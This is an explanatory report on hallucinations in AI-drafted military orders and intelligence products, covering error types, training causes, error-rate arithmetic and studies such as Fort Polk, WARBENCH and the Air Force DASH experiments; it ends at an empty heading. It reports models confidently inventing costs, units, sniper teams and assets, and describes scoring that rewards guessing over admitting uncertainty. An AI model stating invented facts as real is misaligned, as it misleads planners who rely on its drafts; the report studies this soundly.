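# Hallucinated forces, equipment, terrain and doctrine in AI military staff products

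## What a staff product contains and what counts as an invented fact

Military headquarters now use language models to help write orders, estimates and intelligence reports. A language model is an AI system, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. It answers from the patterns it learned and from any documents a user or search tool gives it. Some of its statements are false or unsupported, and researchers call these hallucinations. A draft order may name a battalion that does not exist, give a missile the wrong range or cite a manual that nobody wrote. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read as fluently as true statements.

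### What a staff writes

The commander of a battalion (several hundred soldiers) or larger force has a staff divided into sections, each responsible for one subject, such as intelligence, operations, logistics or communications. The sections collect information, work out options for the commander and turn the commander's decision into instructions. The documents they write for this work are called staff products.

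An operation order tells subordinate units what to do. The US Army writes it in five paragraphs, and its NATO allies use much the same form. The situation paragraph describes enemy forces, friendly forces and terrain. The mission paragraph states the task and its purpose in a sentence or two. The execution paragraph, usually the longest, gives each unit its tasks, timings and boundaries. The sustainment paragraph covers fuel, ammunition, repair and medical care. The command and signal paragraph covers who commands, from where, and on which radio nets. Annexes with tables and map overlays contain most of the numbers.

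An estimate is one section's working assessment of whether a plan is feasible. The logistics officer's estimate, for instance, compares the fuel on hand with the fuel each course of action (each candidate way of doing the mission) would burn. An intelligence report records what somebody saw or intercepted, where and when, how reliable the source is, and what the analyst concludes. Its facts are the hardest to check because the enemy is trying to hide them.

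### The tools in use in late 2026

The most widespread tool is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, and that the ChatGPT version supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. All the services under the department have made GenAI.mil their preferred system. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly count higher than that total. The two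 counts conflict, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. Neither count separates officers who draft orders from clerks who fill in travel forms.

GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, which rules out many real orders and most intelligence reports. The department plans to extend its commercial models to the secret and top-secret networks, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with seven AI companies to do so (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

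Donovan, a decision-support platform from Scale AI, is already available on both classified networks. In May, Harris (2026) announced for the company in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling of its agreement fivefold. Ask Sage, which gives users a choice of many models, runs the Army's Enterprise LLM Workspace. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) covered its extension to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. In January 2026, the Army was still offering the workspace alongside GenAI.mil, while the Air Force was phasing out its own chatbot, NIPRGPT (DefenseScoop, 2026). BigBear.ai, the new owner of Ask Sage, claims in *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage* that the platform has more than 100,000 users.

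Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one picture for commanders and analysts, and language models are only a part of it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Maven now produces staff products directly. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, and it opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon office in charge of Maven became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Its programs continue, but Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, could not get the Pentagon to name Maven's current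 director.

NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in 2025, and a NATO research group is studying military uses of language models. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tried Microsoft's Copilot on a handbook and a mission report and found that it summarised both well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, the answers changed for no apparent reason.

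### One order paragraph and its facts

The following paragraph could come from the execution section of a battalion's order. The units and places are invented, but the weapons and the manual are real. Each checkable fact is in bold.

> **Task Force 2-901 Armor** attacks at **0430 on 14 May** from **Attack Position OAK** to seize the **Kelmer bridge** at **grid NB 417 630**, which carries **80-tonne vehicles**. Team B, with **14 Bradleys**, overwatches from **Hill 214** and engages enemy armour with TOW missiles out to **3,750 metres**. **1-940 Field Artillery** fires in support. No vehicle crosses **Phase Line AMBER** until engineers have cleared the bridge of mines under **ATP 3-90.4**.

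A Bradley is an armoured infantry carrier, TOW is the anti-tank missile it fires, and ATP 3-90.4 is the Army's manual on keeping troops moving past obstacles. A phase line is a control measure, which is a named line, area or point on the map that coordinates movement and fire. The paragraph has 71 words and 12 marked facts. The army keeps an authoritative source for each kind of fact, meaning the document or database it treats as the correct record.

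| Kind of fact | In the paragraph | Where an officer would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Task Force 2-901 Armor; 1-940 Field Artillery | The brigade's list of its units and attachments |
| Equipment | 14 Bradleys; 3,750 metres | Equipment status report; technical manual |
| Place | Kelmer bridge; its grid; its load limit; Hill 214 | Current map; engineers' reconnaissance |
| Time | 0430 on 14 May | The brigade's order |
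| Control measure | Attack Position OAK; Phase Line AMBER | The map overlay issued with the order |
| Publication | ATP 3-90.4 | The Army's index of current publications |

The count of twelve is too low, because the paragraph also implies that the bridge is visible from Hill 214 and within missile range of it, and that the guns can reach the far bank.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a model drafted this paragraph from the brigade's order. If the army has no 1-940 Field Artillery, the draft contains a fabrication, a statement about something that does not exist, and no one will answer Team B's calls for fire. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a civilian example in which a model answered that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.

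A wrong fact is a false statement about a real thing. For example, a draft might give the range of the TOW, a real missile, as 8,000 metres, which is roughly the range of the helicopter-launched Hellfire. A planner who relied on that figure would put Team B on a hill too far away to hit anything.

An unfaithful statement contradicts or adds to the model's source document. If the brigade set the attack for 0530 and the draft has 0430, only a comparison with the brigade's order will expose the error. An addition can be unfaithful and still true, as when the model supplies a correct load limit that the brigade never mentioned. Summaries are especially prone to unfaithful statements. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), two Air Force Institute of Technology researchers, warn in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that even a tool that only summarises could have catastrophic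 effects in war if its false summaries reach senior decision-makers.

An outdated fact was once true. For example, the Kelmer bridge may have carried 80 tonnes until an air strike cracked a pier yesterday, and a draft that still gives that figure will match every older document. This report therefore separates outdated facts from hallucinations, which it defines as fabrications, wrong facts and unfaithful statements. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes errors of time.

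The labels "fabrication" and "unfaithful statement" can overlap. An invented artillery battalion that isn't in the brigade's order is both, so two evaluators can classify the same errors differently and still agree on how many there are.

Inventing a fact is different from using bad judgement. A plan could get all twelve facts right and still send tanks over a bridge covered by enemy guns, and a sensible plan can contain a fictitious phase line. A statement is a factual claim if a record could settle it. "The enemy will probably withdraw north" is a forecast, so it is not a hallucination if it turns out to be wrong. "Three patrols saw vehicles moving north" is a factual claim, because the patrol reports can settle it. Orders create control measures, so a battalion may draw and name its own phase line. An unfamiliar name is an error only if the line is missing from the overlay or clashes with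 the brigade's.

### Why models produce them

In the first stage of training, a language model receives text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and is adjusted to make the actual continuation more likely. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a completion machine, which later training teaches to follow instructions. The model writes by picking one likely piece after another. Military prose has rigid patterns, and a model learns them long before it learns every fact that fills them. For example, "fires in support:" is followed by a number, a hyphen, another number and "Field Artillery". Many numbers fit this pattern, and the procedure includes no check that the battalion exists.

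How often a model gets a fact wrong depends on how common the fact is in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) analyses facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. It shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appears, and for those the model has no reason to favour one date over another. Staff products are full of facts that are rare in the training text or missing from it. Thousands of pages describe the Bradley, but perhaps one gives the load limit of a particular country bridge, and none gives the time of tomorrow's attack.

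A model could still answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *c* of being right then earns *c* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. They propose a stated confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns *c* − (1 − *c*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

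OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The usual scoring counts only right answers, so it ranks o4-mini first even though that model made almost three times as many errors. The later model is better for a staff, because an officer can fill in a blank but may not notice a false statement.

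Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio sets out a proof that every computable language model will answer some questions wrongly. The proof constructs the correct answers to differ from whatever the model outputs, and it allows only one correct answer to each question, so it does not show how often a model will get units or bridges wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that a system never hallucinates if it holds a fixed list of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system could draft very few orders because it can only give answers on its list. The practical problem is to keep a model useful while it abstains where it should.

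### Why small error rates matter

An order is useful only if nearly all of its facts are right. If a product contains *n* independent facts and each is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the density of the Kelmer paragraph, 200 facts take up about 1,200 words. With *p* at 1%, a product of that length has an 87% chance of at least one error and contains two errors on average.

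| Facts in the product | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (the Kelmer paragraph) | 1% | 11% | 46% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To bring the chance of any error in 200 facts down to 10%, a model would have to be wrong only about once in 1,900 facts. The same tool can have an error rate of 1% counted by claim and 87% counted by whole product, so an error rate without its unit is close to useless.

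The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, because a model that gets a battalion's name wrong in the first paragraph will probably repeat the mistake in the next ten. The expected number of errors per product is still two, but fewer products contain them, so the chance of at least one error is usually lower than the formula gives. If either every fact is wrong or none is, the chance falls to 1%. The formula also treats all errors alike, although a misprinted phase line may take a radio call to correct, while a wrong grid for friendly troops may lead to artillery fire on them.

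## Invented and misdescribed units, equipment and quantities

Most facts about units and equipment fit a table with three columns: thing, attribute and value. In the Kelmer paragraph, one row would read "Team B, number of Bradleys, 14" and another "TOW missile, maximum range, 3,750 metres". An officer with the right table can check such a fact in seconds. A language model has no such table and can get any column wrong. It can name a battalion that does not exist, attribute one missile's guidance system to another, or give the wrong number.

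### How a model makes up a battalion

American battalion names follow a short, regular pattern. For example, "1-940 Field Artillery" stands for the 1st Battalion of the 940th Field Artillery Regiment. Suppose an army has 40 artillery regiments, numbers their battalions from 1 to 6 and keeps two battalions active in each regiment. The pattern then allows 240 names, but only 80 belong to real battalions. A model that has learned the pattern and the regiments' numbers, but not which battalions are active, will name a real one only a third of the time.

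Of the 239 wrong names, 160 are fabrications that a search of the army's full list of units would expose. The other 79 would pass that search because they belong to real battalions with missions elsewhere. Only one of the 80 real battalions supports this brigade, so an officer has to check the brigade's own list of attached and supporting units to catch the wrong ones.

A model given the brigade's order can copy a unit's name instead of guessing, but it can still mix parts of different names. If the order mentions 1-940 and 2-930 Field Artillery, for example, the model could combine them into "2-940".

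Language models can also confuse equipment variants. The names of the M2A3 and M2A4 Bradleys differ by one character, and articles about them share most of their vocabulary, so a model associates a feature of one variant almost as strongly with the other. Numbers are even harder to get right, because the same missile may appear in the training text with a maximum range, an effective range, a figure in miles and a figure for an older version. In an early example, a language model gave Breaking Defense plausible but invented dates of birth and graduation for two retired generals.

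*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) roughly measures the gap between recognising a military fact and supplying one. The researchers, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, used models to turn public US doctrine and ten years of defence news into 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right option 92% of the time. When it had to supply the answer itself, a second model graded its correctness at 73 out of 100. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and the grader gives partial credit. GPT-5 had also filtered the questions, which may have raised its scores.

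The team further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 107 million tokens (word pieces) of American military publications and 255,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its multiple-choice score rose from 72% to 86%, but its correctness on open questions, where it had to produce the answer itself, rose only from 55 to 61. The questions deal mostly with concepts, roles and purposes, so the study does not show how often a model gets a designation or a range wrong.

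### Three brigade orders at Fort Polk

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, wrote the fullest account of such errors in live staff work. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, they described an exercise in which the brigade used AI tools at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades fight a mock enemy.

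When the division's order arrived, the staff used a tool to list its tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. Within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. A separate tool drafted the mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the order requires of it. In the twelfth hour, the lead plans officer stood between a whiteboard and a map and talked through the defence for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. A transcription tool recorded the talk, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order in the Army's format.

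The staff also used AI to draft timelines and synchronisation matrices (tables of what each unit does at each hour) and to generate awkward questions about the plan. It kept AI away from the choice of a course of action, the commander's intent and the authority to fire.

The brigade completed three orders in about 23 hours each, which kept it within the Army's rule that a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. The captains say most brigades at a training centre are much slower, but they had no staff working the same problem without AI for comparison.

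The drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, plausible-sounding names of control measures that were not in the original order, and time-distance calculations off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs, the officers and sergeants who run each staff section, caught these errors because they treated the drafts as unchecked. The captains warn that any one of the errors could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a linkup if it had appeared in a published order.

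Each kind of error needs a different check. A made-up control measure can be found by searching the division's order, because its name won't be there. The same search won't catch two phase lines placed in the wrong order, because both exist, so somebody has to compare the draft with the map overlay. Movement times can't be looked up in any document, so an officer has to recalculate them from the route and the speed.

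The tools at Fort Polk worked from the division's order and the transcript, which held the right designations and control measures. Most of the mistakes were therefore unfaithful statements, in this report's terms, and not simply gaps in what a model had learned. The captains do not say at which step each error entered, and the transcription tool could have got a number wrong before any language model processed it. Their account lists only the errors that somebody noticed and gives no counts, so it yields no error rate. They recommend a named validator for each type of product.

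The German company Intrafind says that the chatbot in its iFinder search tool, which the Bundeswehr uses, cannot hallucinate because it works from an organisation's own validated data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) disputes this and argues that the general faults of language models, including hallucination, carry over to such systems. The experience at Fort Polk is another reason to doubt the claim, because the tools there also had official documents and still produced control measures that appear in none of them.

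### Enemy units in staff college exercises

Intelligence products contain more unit and equipment designations than most staff products. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe a student group at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that had no intelligence officer and used Anthropic's Claude to work out which of five plans a fictional enemy was following. The group loaded the scenario documents and told Claude to stay within them, cite them, and stop and ask when information was missing. After 40 scripted events, Claude wrote an assessment that names seven enemy formations by number, including 164, 165 and 715 brigades, along with types of bridging equipment, radar hunters and rocket launchers.

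The students disagreed with the model on a matter of judgement, giving more weight than it did to the enemy's bridging equipment on one route. Noll and McConnell describe no check of the formation numbers against the scenario. A reader who knows the scenario well will argue about what the 165 brigade intends but may not notice if one mention of it should say 164.

In another exercise at the college, the model was meant to invent the enemy. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics there, describes in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) how 61 students formed a division staff while a model acted as the corps headquarters above them. It wrote updates on the enemy and neighbouring divisions, and reports of strike damage. By the third day, after the instructors had fed its own summaries back to it, the model was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead.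 Such invention is useful in an exercise, but on operations the same loop would make one day's summary, including any battalion the model had invented, a source for the next.

Weist warns that models produce plausible but false damage assessments and threat projections even when they have structured data and doctrine to work from, though he gives no example from the exercise. He reports that intelligence and executive summaries, which used to run to three pages at most, now averaged 20. At 400 words a page and the density of facts in the Kelmer paragraph, three pages hold about 200 facts and 20 pages about 1,350. If one fact in a hundred is wrong, the same staff has to find 13 or 14 errors in the longer product instead of two in the shorter one.

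### Equipment variants: the Defense Llama advertisement

In *Defense Llama* (2024), Scale AI announced a version of Meta's Llama 3 model for American national security users of its Donovan platform. The company said it had trained the model on military doctrine and the law of war. Scale AI's website advertised the model with a sample exchange in which a user asks which guided bombs would suit a certain target.

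The Intercept (2024) showed the sample answer to munitions specialists. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said that it gave the wrong variant designation for a warhead and included a penetrating bomb in a size that the US arsenal does not contain. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, found that the answer mixed up features of different bombs. Such errors are to be expected when weapons have similar names and descriptions. He thought the answer was most dangerous for an analyst without munitions training, because it contained "incorrect technical data that a nonspecialist user is less likely to question".

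Scale AI replied that it was ridiculous to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the deployed model's output, and it added the caption "for demo purposes only". It is therefore unclear whether Defense Llama wrote the answer. On launch day, however, the company had given the news site DefenseScoop a private demonstration with the same scenario. The episode is weak evidence of how often the product erred, but better evidence of how such errors survive, since a company selling military expertise published them on its own front page. Meta has since released a successor to Llama 3.

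### Numbers with nothing behind them

A model will also supply a quantity when none of the documents it was given contains one. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the kind of documents the Pentagon writes when it buys a new system. The benchmark was a full set of documents for the Bull Dog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that Defense Acquisition University faculty created to teach the subject. The researchers divided the documents into 52 passages and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude to write each one from a description of the vehicle and its missions.

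The researchers first used software to score how closely the models' text resembled the experts', from 0 to 1. With loose instructions, every model scored almost zero. Once the instructions set a length for each passage, the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. Two people then compared the highest-scoring set, Claude's at 0.99, with the originals by hand.

One passage required the cost of a single vehicle, with a threshold (the least acceptable figure) and an objective (the one to aim for). The models had received no cost data. Claude gave $383 million and $351 million, where the experts gave $0.60 million and $0.50 million. Both of Claude's figures are more than 600 times the experts', and Topcu and colleagues point out that an Abrams tank costs about $15 million. Another passage required the cost of owning the whole fleet, including buying it. The experts gave a threshold of $3.5 billion.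 Claude gave $25 million, less than a tenth of its own figure for one vehicle.

| Cost of the Bull Dog | Experts' threshold | Claude's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | $0.60 million | $383 million |
| Owning the whole fleet | $3,500 million | $25 million |

Both answers were well formed, naming the fiscal years and giving a short rationale in the right jargon. Elsewhere, the experts had written only that the vehicle must obey environmental law, but Claude added an operating temperature range of −20 to +60 °C with no standard or analysis to support it. In a requirement about how fast the vehicle should pass on target data, the experts gave limits in seconds, while Claude gave distances of 10 and 50 kilometres.

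The similarity score measured style, and the set of documents containing these numbers scored highest, at 0.99. A hurried reader who judges a draft by whether it sounds right applies much the same test. Topcu and colleagues thought the model should have declined to give a cost, or at least warned that the figure was unreliable.

All three models are obsolete, and the study covers one teaching case whose writers chose the "true" costs. Newer models know far more. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that four commercial systems passed the college's oral examination in early 2026, though two of them made factual slips. But general knowledge cannot supply the price of a vehicle that does not exist. Noll and McConnell's enemy assessment has a milder version of the problem. It put the most likely enemy plan at "60–65%", and they describe no calculation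 behind that range.

One remedy is to have separate software do the arithmetic instead of the language model. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025), from the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, describes a system that uses a model to write reports on simulated battles. Zhang and Li found that a single instruction did not produce a good report, so their system has the model extract the data and check its work over several rounds, and calls separate software tools to compute the metrics and draw the figures.

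### WARBENCH and the 125 sniper teams

Newer models also invent quantities and capabilities even when the prompt lists what is available. For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries, places and weapons, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to remember from its training. Nine models then each acted as commander and wrote a course of action.

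Three of the models being tested also marked the answers against checklists. An answer could earn three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of resources, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1. On 27 scenarios, AI judges with an expert checklist agreed with human experts about legal violations 89% of the time on average, compared with 71% without it.

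Averaged over all scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.77 and 0.84. Three large open-weight models scored about 0.65 to 0.71. Three small models that run on a laptop scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and did worse when compressed to save memory. All nine did worse in towns and mountains than in the desert, and when one side was much stronger. Compliance with the law of war ranged from 92% of decisions for Claude to 31% for the smallest model. Letting models reason before answering raised decision quality by only 0.02 and compliance by about four percentage points.

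WARBENCH tests how models perform when the facts in the prompt are incomplete or conflicting, but it does not count false facts, since none of its ten points is for accuracy as such. Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers deleted 40% of the sentences in a scenario, to 0.52 when they deleted 60%, and to 0.48 when they instead replaced 40% of the tactical data with conflicting reports. The models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other. When the deletions removed terrain but left troop numbers, the models often reduced the problem to a comparison of troop numbers. They did not usually ask for more information.

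Li and colleagues print one full answer, which came from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. A government force holds the palace with four tanks, two helicopters at the airport and about 400 infantry who are almost out of ammunition. DeepSeek sent 150 of the infantry behind the tanks and split the other 250 into 125 two-man sniper and observer teams. Li and colleagues call this a "complete disconnect from military doctrine and the provided inventory".

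The plan's arithmetic is correct (150 and 250 make 400, and 250 men make 125 pairs), so a program that checked only totals would pass it. But the plan turns ordinary infantry into 125 teams of trained snipers, with rifles that the scenario does not list. An order cannot create sniper teams the way it can create a phase line. The same answer also uses a captured rebel radio and a signals intelligence team, neither of which is in the scenario's list of assets.

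### Purpose-built planners: the Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force reports much better results from a different kind of software. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Company and Air Force teams had about two weeks to write small programs, called microservices, that each help with one step of planning an air operation. The programs plug into a framework called the Transformational Model. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the framework divides an operation into units, events and relationships and proposes an action for each, such as striking an enemy force or resupplying a friendly one.

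Such a planner has a narrower job than a chatbot. A program that matches weapons to targets cannot make up a battalion if it can only choose from a list of weapons, though it can still choose badly. Some of the programs may have contained language models, since the officer in charge spoke of the risks of using them, but the published accounts do not identify which ones.

| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
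|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Respond to a range of operational problems | Choose the best weapon system for a target | Write whole courses of action |
| People alone | Baseline | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid |
| With AI | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best system |
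| Reported errors | On a par with people | Some options subtly unworkable | No hallucinations observed |

In DASH-1, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of their gain may have come from practice. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the framework, said that the machines' errors were comparable to human error.

DASH-2 had the most dramatic speeds, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machine's options were not completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as not considering which sensor was right for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports another of the general's examples, in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons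 under cloud.

The Air Force's own account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes, but Henley doesn't give their error rate. She also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, far more than a staff could check by hand in that time.

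In the cloud example, the weapon was real, and nothing suggests that the program had its name or range wrong. The program had failed to connect the weapon with the weather. A planning program can make this kind of error because it lacks a relevant factor, whereas a chatbot may add false information. The general blamed the two-week development period, which left no time to build in every factor.

DASH-3 tested longer courses of action with American, British and Canadian operators. The best of several AI tools produced options that were 97% viable and tactically valid, against 48% for people, and Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, said that his team had observed no hallucinations (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Since about 3% of the best tool's options were invalid, the team must have counted unworkable options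 separately from hallucinations. This report does the same, so a tool with no reported hallucinations may still make other errors.

Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The performance figures were unclassified approximations because the real data is classified.

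The DASH-3 simulation did not include weather, the source of the known errors in DASH-2. Operators announced weather effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the result does not show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan a force can carry out.

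## Terrain, grid coordinates and movement times

An officer can check a battalion's name or a missile's range against a list. Geographical facts are harder to check because most of them relate two or more places. Whether Hill 214 overlooks the Kelmer bridge depends on their positions and the height of the ground between them. No list gives the answer, so somebody has to work it out from a map. A language model may write "Team B overwatches from Hill 214" without having worked this out.

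### Why geography is hard for a language model

A language model processes a grid reference as a string of characters, and two similar strings can refer to points far apart. NATO forces give positions in the Military Grid Reference System, which divides most of the world into squares 100 km wide and labels each with two letters. In the reference NB 417 630, the first three digits mean 41.7 km east of the left edge of square NB, and the last three mean 63.0 km north of its bottom edge. Changing the last digit by one moves the point 100 metres, while changing the first digit by one moves it 10 km.

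Place names are also ambiguous. Armies often name a hill after its height in metres, so a Hill 214 appears on many map sheets, and towns in different provinces share names. A model that has processed text about several places with the same name can give one the position of another.

Distances and directions between places rarely appear in text. A hundred towns form 4,950 pairs, and writers have recorded the distance and bearing for only a few of them. The model has to calculate the rest from coordinates, which it may have wrong.

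Geographical errors in a draft fall into four types:

| Error | In the Kelmer attack | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented place | A ford at "Kelmer Mill", which no map shows | Searching an index of place names |
| Wrong coordinates | The bridge at grid NB 630 417 | Plotting the reference on a map |
| Wrong spatial relation | Team B on the east bank, when Hill 214 is on the west | Comparing the sentence with the map |
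| Wrong travel time | A road march of 68 minutes that really takes 105 | Recalculating from the route and the speed |

An invented place is a fabrication. The other three are wrong facts, or unfaithful statements if the model's source document had them right.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a supply point lies at 234 064 and a draft gives it as 064 234. The true point is 23.4 km east and 6.4 km north of the corner of the grid square, but the draft puts it 6.4 km east and 23.4 km north. The swap moves the supply point 17 km west and 17 km north, which is about 24 km in a straight line. A model can easily make this mistake because its training text contains both orders. Military grids put the easting first, while latitude and longitude usually put the north–south figure first.

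Both references are well formed, so a program that checks only the format will accept them. Plotting the false one will probably expose it, because a point 24 km away is likely to fall outside the battalion's area. A smaller error is harder to spot on the map. If the supply point were at 234 236, swapping the easting and northing would move it only 280 metres, which could still send a convoy to the wrong farm.

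Travel times go wrong through missing steps. Suppose a column has to cover 24 km of road at 16 km/h. The first vehicle arrives after 90 minutes. If the column takes 15 minutes to pass any one point, the last vehicle arrives after 105. A model might use the straight-line distance of 18 km, forget the passing time, or do both:

| Calculation | Driving time | Passing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
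| Correct | 90 min | 15 min | 105 min |
| Straight line instead of road | 67.5 min | 15 min | 82.5 min |
| Passing time forgotten | 90 min | 0 | 90 min |
| Both mistakes | 67.5 min | 0 | 67.5 min |

All four totals are plausible. If the whole column has to arrive by 0430, it must leave by 0245. A planner who trusts the 68-minute figure will send it at 0322, and the last vehicle will arrive at 0507. The 37-minute delay is about the size of the timing errors in the Fort Polk drafts.

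### Places and directions without a map

In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured what models know about real places. They built a database of places, areas and roads from public map data and turned it into 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city. One question offers an invented café, a real library and "none of the other options", and asks which is in Beijing. Others ask which roads meet or how large an area is.

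The best of 20 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 50% of the Beijing questions right, and GPT-4o got 44%. Random guessing would score 36%. Models did somewhat better on New York and worse in regions with less coverage. When they were wrong, they more often rejected a real place or connection than accepted an invented one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. A similar error in a terrain estimate would be to state that a river has no other crossing when it has two.

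These models date from early 2025 or before, but later models can also misremember positions. Cafés and road lengths are obscure facts, as are most of the facts in a terrain estimate. *KilometerVision* (2026) tests models on videos of long journeys. In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on wrongly memorised coordinates of landmarks. None of the models tested tried to track position by adding up movements.

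Language models make mistakes about directions even when the question contains everything needed to answer it. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on simple scenes, such as a person walking along the east shore of a lake, and asked which direction the lake was in. The lake is to the west, but for a person on the east shore of an island, the sea is to the east. A model that merely associates "east shore" with "east" gets the island right and the lake wrong. It could make the same mistake whenever a military order mentions a river bank.

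OpenAI's o1 did best, answering 92% of questions correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight directions, but it scored only 55% on questions about travelling along a road. Five models most often erred by giving the opposite direction, and eleven by being 90 degrees off. Scores also changed with irrelevant details, such as whether the person was walking or riding a unicycle. At o1's overall error rate of 8%, an order with 20 statements about direction would contain one or two errors on average.

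### Reading a map

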